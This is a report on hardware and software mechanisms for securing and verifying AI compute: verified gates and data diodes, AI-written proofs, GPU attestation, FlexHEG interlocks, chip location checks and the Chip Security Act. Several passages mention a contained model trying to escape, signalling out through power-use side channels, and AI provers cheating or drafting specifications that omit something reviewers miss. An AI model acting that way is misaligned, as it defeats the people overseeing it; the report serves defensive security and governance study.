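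The surviving design has fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and almost no staff on site. It runs intermittently, for users who can wait. Each restriction helps security. Fixed software keeps a proof valid, which is valuable given how much work it takes to change seL4, and a small staff leaves few people to bribe. But a model there cannot look anything up on the web, and a known flaw may go unfixed for days. Since accelerators in a large cluster fail daily, the operator must either let failed ones accumulate or admit repair staff. RAND accepts that such limits rule out general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

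### Can it be built now?

RAND says that these facilities can be built today with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. The new design leaves out training, the network and regular updates, which makes the two judgements easier to reconcile.

Suppliers already sell certified data diodes, and seL4 shows that a team can prove several thousand lines of difficult code correct. Cost is not much of an obstacle if the proved parts stay small. Trustworthy Systems has put the cost of verified software at $200 to $400 a line, so a 1,200-line gate would cost less than $500,000, a tiny part of the price of a data centre.

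The accelerators are harder to prove correct. Dalrymple said in 2025 that somebody still had to add Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verify them, which would take a lot of work. Partitioning avoids part of this problem. If the accelerators are in a realm and every exit from it is proved correct, a faulty driver cannot send the weights out faster than the gate allows. But it can still corrupt the answers, and RAND's design is meant to provide integrity as well as confidentiality.

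A separate project funded by RAND's own AI security centre also suggests some caution, because it shows that proving even a short piece of working network code correct is not yet routine. *High Voltage*, from the verification company Galois, describes an attempt to prove correct the roughly 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up connections in WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted links. Galois and its partner Math, Inc. will use AI to write the proofs, and they would count a detailed account of why they failed as a useful result. The design doesn't depend on the outcome, because a protocol written specially for a secure data centre could be simpler than WireGuard, and people could prove it correct by hand.

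RAND advises its readers to begin detailed design and prototyping, which is sensible but also shows the limits of the claim "can be built today". The claim is credible for the separate parts, but for the whole building it will remain a forecast until someone has built a prototype and a red team has spent months attacking it.

### Can AI make proofs cheap?

Most of a cluster's software is ordinary code that changes every week, and at seL4's rate of progress nobody would ever prove it correct. The British research agency ARIA is funding a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, in the hope that AI systems will make such proofs practical. When the programme started in 2024, it aimed mainly to show that powerful AI could work in critical industries behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, the programme's director, revised the plan in May 2026 because AI had advanced faster than ARIA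 expected and early international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for AI-written proofs and on cybersecurity.

Ammann argues that AI has made code easier to write without making it easier to trust. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, which would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The part of the seL4 proof that was specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. At the same effort per line, proving the toolkit correct would take about 23 person-years.

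Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, which is the technical case for optimism. An AI system can make thousands of bad guesses, or even try to cheat, and the checker will reject everything that doesn't follow. Proofs about some physical systems can be checked just as easily. Suppose a cooling controller halves the temperature error *x* every minute. The function *V*(*x*) = *x*² can serve as a certificate that the error shrinks from any starting point. After a minute its value is (*x*/2)² = *x*²/4, which is smaller than *x*² unless the error is already zero. Finding such a function for a complicated system may take a huge search. Ammann would have AI do the search and a small trusted program check the result. She also wants a shared database that many AI agents can use at once and that accepts a change to a program only if it comes with a valid proof.

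Several groups already work this way. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean. Two AI provers then fill in the proofs, and Lean checks each one. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar approach for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows. AI agents write the proofs, and people review the formal statements of the public standards and main properties.

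Figures for time saved are scarcer. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify its new protocol VEIL. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper about the protocol, and it found a real bug. That ratio is much lower than seL4's, where the proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel. But this is one company's account of its own protocol, and the mathematics of a protocol is easier to verify than old C code inside Linux. The WireGuard project would be a better test, because it aims to cut person-years of verification to days or weeks, on code that was not written with proof in mind.

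Succinct's account also shows that people still have to review the theorem statements. The checker could not detect when a theorem was stated too weakly, and staff found most such problems only after they had built a tool for reviewing the statements. Ammann expects this to become general. As AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must be able to understand. She leaves open how much AI can help if the systems themselves are unreliable or badly aligned. A checker protects against a bad proof, but an AI system that also drafts the specification could leave out something that no reviewer notices. In its 2026 call for projects, ARIA therefore sought teams to attack verified components as well as teams to build them.

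### What a proof leaves out

Even experts get specifications wrong. The firm Symbolic Software (2026) reported in February three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, the cryptographic library that Bhargavan's team works on. In one of them, the formal specification used the wrong rounding for a step of a public encryption standard, so a proof that the code matched the specification would not show that it followed the standard. An earlier post by Symbolic Software (2026) recounts that in November 2025 part of the library had produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. The proofs had not guaranteed the right output on both. Symbolic Software is in a bitter public dispute with the library's maker, so its conclusions about the whole field deserve some caution, but anyone can check a rounding rule against the published standard. Bhargavan also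 reports a success for verification, in which his team's work on the same code uncovered KyberSlash, a leak through the time that divisions take, which was also present in other groups' unverified libraries.

Preventing timing leaks depends partly on the hardware. Bhargavan's checks prevent secret-dependent timing in the source code, but he warns that the compiler can reintroduce such leaks and that attackers can exploit the processor's internal workings. Apple partly addresses this with a processor feature that makes the timing of certain operations independent of the data. Most chips in an AI cluster are closed designs, so outsiders have no model of them to prove anything about. Ammann says that anyone who didn't produce a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

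Dalrymple is very confident about software, but thinks it "less clearly possible" to secure hardware against someone who can open it or pick up its electromagnetic emissions. Under a treaty, the attacker may be the cluster's operator. A diode stops data from going the wrong way down a fibre, but it doesn't stop a program from signalling to an accomplice by varying the building's power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) addresses this problem, which matters because monitoring the cables works only if nearly all communication goes through them.

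The largest gap is between what can be proved about the gate and what can be proved about the model behind it. Some properties of a very small model can be proved. The toy house-price model, with its weights of 3,000 and −500, will always give an answer between 130,000 and 300,000 for floor areas from 50 to 100 and ages from 0 to 40. Real networks contain units that switch on or off depending on the input, and 300 such units have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations, too many to check one by one. Faster methods calculate a range for each layer in turn, but the ranges tend to widen until they are useless. Ammann concedes that a direct proof may not be feasible even for a network that balances a power grid, where "stable" has an exact meaning. She hopes for certificates found by AI, or for a simpler backup controller that takes over when a monitor detects trouble.

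It is hard even to state what should be proved about a model that answers questions in English, because nobody has a formula for "harmful advice" to put in the specification. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) gave a meeting in August the more modest aim of putting guaranteed boundaries around AI systems whose behaviour is unpredictable. Our gate is such a boundary. Its proof covers every possible message, so it holds for any model, including one that is trying to escape, but the gate would still let through harmful advice in the agreed format.

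## What can a chip's attestation show about the software it runs?

Even if a gate's program has been proved correct, an outsider can't tell from the proof whether a machine is running it. Remote attestation can help. A chip measures the software it starts and signs a statement of the result that others can check remotely. A valid statement shows that particular code started on a particular kind of chip. How much this evidence can be trusted depends on who made the chip and who has access to it.

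### How a hospital might check a rented server

A hospital might send patient notes to a model on a rented server and not want the server's owner to read them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, distinguishes three roles in attestation. The server is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier evaluates that evidence, and is usually software that the hospital can run itself or leave to a service. The hospital is the relying party, because it acts on the result.

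Attestation begins in the factory, where the chip maker burns a secret key into the chip. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model. Only a small security circuit on the chip can use the secret key, so the server's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

When the server starts, the chip or the software already running takes the hash of each new component before handing over control. This is called measured boot. The chip keeps the result in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If the register holds *R* and the next component has the code *C*, the new value is

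*R*′ = H(*R*, H(*C*)).

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious driver cannot erase the record that it loaded. Changing one byte of any component, or swapping the order of two components, changes the final value. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on a cluster, measures the firmware, the core of the operating system, the initial files and the user programs.

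The verifier now sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip signs a report containing that number, the final register value and the chip's firmware version. Without the random number, the owner could record a valid report, change the software and replay the old report. The report should also include the hash of a public key that the software has just created for its encrypted connection. Otherwise the owner could pass the challenge to a machine running the expected software, return that machine's report, and receive the patient notes on a machine running something else.

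The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the chip maker, and compares the register value with a list of known-good values. Somebody has to produce that list by building the approved software and hashing it. Few hospitals can review an operating system, so they would probably rely on the supplier or an auditor.

If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the key for the notes so that only the attested software can use it. Until then the notes are unreadable on the server. A server with altered software never gets the key, so the check is much harder to ignore than a report that someone can file without acting on it. Several companies already run AI services this way.

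### The processor and the accelerator

An AI server needs this protection on both its host processor and its accelerator. The host processor provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that isolates code and data even from the machine's owner. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine by encrypting its memory with a key that the server's administrators don't have. The accelerator needs protection too because it runs the model and can only compute on the weights and the notes in readable form.

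Nvidia extended the protection to the accelerator with its H100, the first commercial GPU to offer confidential computing. Nvidia publishes few technical details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. The H100 has its own factory secret key and goes through its own attestation. It derives the key that signs its reports from the factory key and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different signing key.

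The software that verifies the GPU runs inside the protected virtual computer, so the hospital has to check the host processor's report as well. The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, queries one Nvidia service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and downloads the known-good values from another.

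The processor and GPU then agree on session keys for the link between them. Since the GPU cannot read the virtual computer's private memory, the software encrypts the notes and puts them in a shared staging area. The GPU fetches and decrypts them inside its own protected memory. Answers come back the same way, so a person who taps the link sees only encrypted data.

Confidential mode also blocks most of the window through which administrators normally inspect the chip. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in that window with the mode on. They found that 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has documented few of these positions, and the researchers asked it to explain what they do and why they need to stay visible. The researchers also found that the chips encrypt the contents of commands but leave much of the metadata readable, which reveals something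 about the GPU's activity.

The same team found no leak in the path that carries users' data and model weights, but they could not rule one out because Nvidia's software for that path is closed. The hospital therefore has to trust Nvidia that the path it cares about most does not leak.

### Thousands of chips

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 of them. When several H100s work together in confidential mode, they encrypt traffic to and from the host processor but, for speed, leave traffic between GPUs unencrypted. Someone who could tap the connections between GPUs might read or alter that traffic.

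Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, adds the missing encryption. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran eight Blackwell B200s in confidential mode in a single server. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data moving between servers still has to pass through the host processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on performance. A newer standard would admit the GPU and network card directly into the protected area, and according to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained the first pieces of support for it in February 2026.

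A cluster with 80,000 accelerators in eight-chip servers would produce 10,000 processor reports and 80,000 GPU reports, few enough for software to check automatically. *C8s* combines the two kinds of evidence into one report for each server.

Valid attestation reports show that each server started properly, but it is harder to work out which model the servers trained together and on what data, which is what an auditor wants to know. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may give auditors too little information about a job that uses many.

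Baker and colleagues suggest workload certificates, in which the chip signs a statement of the code and data that produced a result. For example, if server A signs the hash of the gradients it sent and server B signs the hash of the gradients it received, an auditor could match the two. By repeating this, the auditor could follow a training run from its random starting weights to the finished model. The operator might withhold an embarrassing certificate. Baker and colleagues think secure boot could prevent this if nobody can disable it, because the chip would then run only approved system software, which always issues certificates. They regard recognising weights and data that an operator has deliberately disguised as an unsolved problem.

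### What confidential computing costs

Confidential mode hardly affects arithmetic on the GPU, but it slows communication to and from it. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured the slowdown on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, also used one H100, but repeatedly swapped models in and out of its memory. The table gives their results, and those of Asad and Grunseid, as the share of ordinary throughput lost in confidential mode.

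| Test | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: one H100, two models under steady load | 15% and 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues: one H100, swapping models | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid: one B200, inference with standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid: one B200, inference with patched software | Usually under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid: four or eight B200s, tuned inference with long answers | 1.5–3% |
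| Asad and Grunseid: eight B200s, training | 10–12%, or 20% with 8-bit numbers |

Much of this range comes from software. The host processor sends the GPU a stream of small jobs, and confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test, the software sent about 185 jobs for each step of an answer, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured time rose by about 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8. When Asad and Grunseid bundled all the jobs in an artificial test into one package, the running time in confidential mode fell from 2.41 times the ordinary running time to 1.04 times.

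Better software cannot eliminate the performance loss from encrypting traffic between GPUs. The loss occurs mainly while the model reads the prompt, so it is proportionally larger for short answers. On eight B200s, it fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers.

Swapping models is slow because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second on that link, against 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, a 70-gigabyte model takes 20 seconds to load instead of 1.4.

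For commercial inference, this overhead looks tolerable. Wang and colleagues advise setting aside 15–25% extra capacity on a single H100, and report that users waited 22–28% longer for the first word of an answer. The decision is bigger for training, because at a loss of 10–12%, a run that needed $300 million of computing would need another $33–41 million.

These tests measured only speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection worked, and Wang and colleagues ran their server with secure boot turned off.

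### What a valid report establishes

A valid report shows the hospital that the approved code started on a genuine H100 in confidential mode, but not that the code is harmless. If the approved program sends the owner a copy of every patient note, its hash will still match. Someone still has to read the program or prove something about it, and attestation then shows that the server started the same program. The measurement also leaves out weights that the server loads later. The approved program can hash them and add the hash to the report, but this shows the hospital only which model it is using.

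Attestation can help with testing a model. A regulator might want to keep its test questions secret, while a developer wants to keep its model's weights secret. Both inspect a test program in advance, then send it their encrypted data. The program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and releases only a signed score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this method for safety benchmarks and acknowledges that everyone involved still depends on the hardware provider.

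A chip's attestation report describes the software as it was at startup. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the approved program, the recorded hash stays the same. Encrypting the memory does not help either, because the intruder is inside the protected area.

A valid report does not show that no other cluster exists, since the verifier only requests reports from declared chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not even reveal where a machine is. Attestation can therefore support the correctness of a claim that a cluster ran only inference, but somebody has to find any undeclared chips by other means.

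The secrecy also protects customers who are doing something dangerous. Nvidia's detailed profiling tools turn off in confidential mode because their measurements could leak protected data. A cloud company that has to report large training runs would know less about what its customers are computing, though it could still see how many chips they rent and how much power they use.

Finally, the report does not show whether the maker's keys can be trusted. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that a chip maker working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake device. A hospital that accepted the fake device would send it the key to the notes, though the agency would not necessarily be able to read data on genuine machines that are already running.

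Honest makers also make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Attestation gives some protection, because the report includes the firmware version and the hospital can refuse a server that lacks the latest fix. The verifier's own software can also contain mistakes. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for packaging that software safely, notes that a faulty component can still produce false results even if it is authorised.

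### When the operator is the suspect

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the confidentiality of the latest Intel and AMD TEEs. SecurityWeek reported that this could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia GPUs that rely on those TEEs. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also said they were out of scope and that it had no plans to provide mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

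Security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to protect against. Customers could easily have thought so. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may have physical access to the host, watch the link between processor and GPU, and remove the GPU. They exclude more sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's package. Intel and AMD exclude more physical attacks than this, so a buyer needs to know exactly which ones each company excludes.

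The vendors' reply is reasonable for the hospital. Its cloud company locks its buildings and would lose customers if its own staff attacked them. The more likely threats are a dishonest administrator who logs in to the server or an intruder on the network. Confidential computing makes both attacks much harder, because a password is no longer enough and the attacker needs unsupervised physical access to the server.

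A state suspected of breaking a treaty has time to tamper with the hardware, because it owns the building, employs the guards and can take a server apart over several months. If the attestation's guarantee holds only as long as nobody tampers with the hardware, an inspector who relies on it is assuming the good behaviour that the inspection is meant to check. A clean report from such a site is weak evidence unless someone the inspector trusts has been watching the machines.

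Baker and colleagues propose adding random inspections and tamper-evident cameras. These would make attestation useful again, but inspectors would rely on seals and people as much as on the chip. The developer may still accept this, because it would rather have cameras on its racks than let a foreign official read its code.

### Whose chip, and whose keys?

In commercial use, the hospital, the cloud company and the developer can easily trust the hardware because they all already have reason to trust its maker. They have bought the chip maker's products for years, it would lose a lot of business if it cheated them, and they could sue it.

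Rival states have no such arrangement. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies. For an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia certifies the device, publishes the known-good values and runs the service that checks for revoked certificates. A Chinese inspector at an American cluster would therefore have to rely on an American company for all three to check whether the Americans were being honest. American inspectors would have the same problem at a cluster of Huawei chips.

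The situation is different when the United States checks how a foreign buyer uses exported Nvidia chips. The American government is more likely to trust Nvidia, so the certificates give it some assurance. But the buyer has unlimited physical access to the chips, and may also fear that Nvidia has hidden a back door in them. Cameras would address the American concern about physical access, but not the buyer's concern about a back door.

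Baker and colleagues discuss ways to rely less on the chip's maker. The chip could accept system software approved by an agreed verifier instead of by the maker. Designers could publish the security circuits for both sides to examine, and inspectors could scan finished chips to check that they match the published design. None of this is routine for leading AI chips. Most of it would require changes to the chip or its supply chain, which is one reason some researchers prefer to do the checking in a separate processor beside the chip. Ansari says attestation of AI workloads on accelerators needs more research before governments can rely on it.

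The options are worse for chips already in use, because nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation chips will be robust, though they say existing features might be good enough. They estimate that replacing four million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

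## Could chips enforce rules on their own use and show where they are?

Attestation can record which software a chip loaded, but it can't stop the owner from loading something else later. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is meant to enforce rules on the chip's use. A small processor sealed in beside each AI chip would check the chip's work against agreed rules and halt the chip if it broke one. Location verification is more modest. It estimates roughly where a chip is by timing the chip's replies to signals. FlexHEG is still a design with early prototypes, but Nvidia already offers software that locates its chips, and in early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring some form of location check on exported chips.

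### A second processor in a sealed case

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea for use in agreements between states that have no third party they both trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) worked out the engineering for ARIA, the British research agency.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, a guarantee processor reads the data going to and from the accelerator, checks it against the rules in its program, and signs a certificate if the accelerator followed them. The developer can show the certificate to a rival state without revealing the model. Because this processor is small and doesn't have to be fast, outsiders could audit it much more easily than a whole accelerator. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and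 acting on the majority result, so that one with a hidden back door couldn't approve a violation by itself.

The owner has physical possession of the hardware, so a secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor. One way to build it is to run a conducting mesh through the walls and keep measuring its resistance, which changes if a drill cuts the mesh. How the enclosure should respond to tampering depends on the agreement. If inspectors only need to check past compliance, it just has to show that someone opened it. If the chip must also enforce the rules in future, the enclosure has to wipe the keys and destroy the chip before the attacker gets in, for instance by discharging a capacitor through it. Otherwise the owner could remove the guarantee processor and carry on computing.

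Heat makes such a case difficult to build, because air or liquid has to pass through the walls without leaving a way in for tools. A case around a whole rack would be quicker to design, but technicians could not open it to replace failed accelerators, and an attacker who got into it could reach all of them. In 2025 only four devices held the top rating under the US standard for tamper protection, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate what it would cost per device.

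The guarantee processor could also fail if the owner could choose what information reaches it. The design therefore places it on the accelerator's data path, in a position called the interlock, so that all instructions and data have to pass through it. Nobody then needs to trust or disclose the accelerator's inner workings.

The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the case, and the work this takes depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations for each byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second and exchanges 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators, so encrypting that traffic would take

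900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. For traffic to the chip's own memory the figure is about 11%, and for the slower link that leads to the wider network it is about 0.5%. This is one argument for putting the interlock in the network card, which Petrie and Aarne consider the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Customers can already swap it, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks. But a network card doesn't carry the traffic between accelerators in the same rack. To check what happens there it would have to read samples of their memory, and a skilled attacker might falsify those readings.

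### Who may join the cluster, and who may change the rules

Suppose a rule limits training runs to 1,000 accelerators. Before the run starts, the operator declares which accelerators will send data to which. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and looks up its recipients' public keys, either in a local table or through an outside service that can also refuse permission. It then generates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts a copy of that key for each approved recipient, and sends out the encrypted copies. A 1,001st accelerator would not be in the declaration, so it would receive no key and could not decrypt the traffic.

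Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, because AI clusters often send the same data to many machines at once. An attacker who breaks open one recipient can use the keys inside it to read or forge messages from every sender that was sending to it. If each sender occasionally signed with its permanent key, the signatures would expose the forgeries but not the eavesdropping.

Rules go out of date, so the guarantee processor accepts new ones if enough authorised parties have signed them. With a threshold of five signatures out of seven, no single government could tighten or abolish the rules, but choosing the seven signatories would still be a political question. A small change to a number could require fewer signatures than a new program.

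An operator who dislikes an update might not install it. To prevent this, the chip could require a new licence every three months, and each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules still allowed. Without a valid licence, the guarantee processor would stop the accelerator. The licence could arrive on a memory stick or through a data diode, so the cluster could stay offline, and the chip wouldn't send out any information without its owner's knowledge.

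That arrangement could also force owners to accept ever stricter rules or lose their machines. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent fallback, a simple version of the rules that any owner may return to, which might limit only the size of a cluster. However, nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation.

### Counting to 10²⁶ without seeing the model

Petrie and Aarne examine in detail a rule limiting the number of operations that go into a model. At a plausible working rate of 400 trillion operations a second each, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Each accelerator does only a tiny share of that work, which looks like ordinary matrix multiplication, so the interlocks have to add up the shares.

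A single running total would count some operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

The interlocks avoid the mistake by keeping a separate entry for every source. At the start the operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory, and its interlock picks a new identifier and sets its own count to zero. Whenever an accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, *L*. The receiving interlock goes through the sources *s* one by one and keeps the higher figure:

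*L*_B(*s*) ← max(*L*_B(*s*), *L*_A(*s*)).

The entries in B's log then add up to the number of operations that could have influenced B's data. In the example, A's log ends up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so the log for a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes, which an 800-gigabit link can transmit in 0.3 milliseconds.

The interlock halts the job when the total reaches 10²⁶ operations. It counts operations without recording what they compute. The log that leaves the cluster contains identifiers, counts and a few hashes, and the operator can reduce it to one signed number. An inspector learns how much computing went into the model but gets no weights, code or training data.

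The obvious way to cheat is to train up to the limit, save the half-finished model, and bring it back the next day labelled "training data", with an operation count of zero. To prevent this, the interlock hashes everything that comes in. A large file needs either an auditor's signed statement that it is, for example, human writing, or proof that its hash existed at least three months earlier, such as an entry in a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would then take ten restarts and at least 30 months, although ten runs have only nine waits between them, which makes 27 months plus the computing time. Small amounts of data could come in without either form of evidence as long as the log kept track of the total.

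The scheme reliably adds up the local counts but doesn't produce them. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock can learn what its own accelerator did from the chip's counters, the instructions sent to it or its power use. Ansari considers those counters weak evidence against a hostile operator. The scheme also misses work whose results were never sent on, such as thousands of failed attempts at writing one good training example.

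Most rules are harder to check than this one. To show, for example, that a run involved no reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the guarantee processor would need a record of which operations produced which data. The developer would declare every operation, and the processor would recompute a random sample of them. The record would grow by about a gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators, so the processors would have to analyse it in pieces. Petrie and Aarne regard this as the most valuable research problem in the field and budget roughly 24 person-years for the record and its tools alone.

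### Firmware, retrofit or new chip

A FlexHEG could be new firmware on processors that accelerators already contain, a part added to finished accelerators, or a block designed into future ones.

| Version | Strength | Petrie and Aarne's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Close to the chip's data, but hard for outsiders to audit, and a well-timed voltage glitch can defeat the signature check on some devices | Deployment in 2–4 years if integration proves easy |
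| Retrofit | Open to audit, but easier to detach from the accelerator, so it depends heavily on the enclosure | Deployment in 2–4 years if integration proves easy |
| Integrated | Hardest to detach or deceive, with the best access to data | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips |

The lower estimates cover only the time to first deployment. The estimate for integrated hardware starts when a chip maker begins serious work. It allows 1 to 4 years to get the block into all leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years until the previous generation is no longer useful for developing leading models. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data-centre building. If a manufacturer had started on integrated chips when they published in April 2025, it could have met that date only near the fast end of the 1-to-4-year range, and older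 chips without the block would have stayed useful for years afterwards.

All three versions need help from industry. The chip will run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and a retrofitted network card needs a data-centre operator willing to install it. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a working system from an outside team at $10 million to $100 million. The 2024 prototype was designed to cost less than $5,000 a unit, but not to meet the full security requirements. A tamper-evident retrofit looks like the sensible first target, since inspectors could use it under a treaty without waiting for a case that a state cannot defeat.

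### How a delay limits distance

For export controls, a government only needs to know which country a chip is in. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several methods and found signal timing the most promising.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the procedure. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. As in attestation, the message should contain a fresh random number. The server measures the time *t* between sending and receiving. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to go both ways, so the distance *d* is at most

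*d* ≤ 200,000 × *t* / 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds) therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

A landmark in Singapore can test whether a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia is actually on Hainan, an island in southern China about 2,000 kilometres from the landmark. A chip there could not reply in less than 20 milliseconds, so a reply in 8 milliseconds rules Hainan out. Cable detours and switches add delay, but this only makes the chip look further away than it is. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around the landmark, so several landmarks narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap.

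The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China. A careful verifier should also allow for radio links, in which signals travel about 50% faster than in fibre. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds could then come from up to 1,500 kilometres away.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server that contacted it. A slow reply is little evidence of location, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or behind a congested router in Kuala Lumpur. Somebody has to decide what happens after a slow or missing reply, because if there is no consequence, a smuggler can simply blame the network.

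Relays wouldn't hide a chip's location either. Someone could put a computer in Malaysia that passes the message on to a chip in China, but the message would still have to travel to China and back, and the extra delay would show that the chip isn't in Malaysia.

If someone steals a chip's key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can answer for a chip in China, and the procedure correctly measures the computer's location instead of the chip's. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests.

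Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia without importing any. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a separate Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for some of this rented computing.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that advanced chips sold abroad have not gone to a barred country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three permitted methods: site inspections, attestations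 by the company (its sworn word, not a report signed by hardware), and signals from the chip. The department would choose among these methods, which differ greatly in strength.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted deadlines are clear. Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have the same year to write a rule making companies report failed checks and signs of tampering. It would then have until the end of the second year to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.

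Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. An operator who knows the date of an inspection can bring the chips back for the day.

The main public dispute is about whether the signals would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, co-sponsors the bill. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

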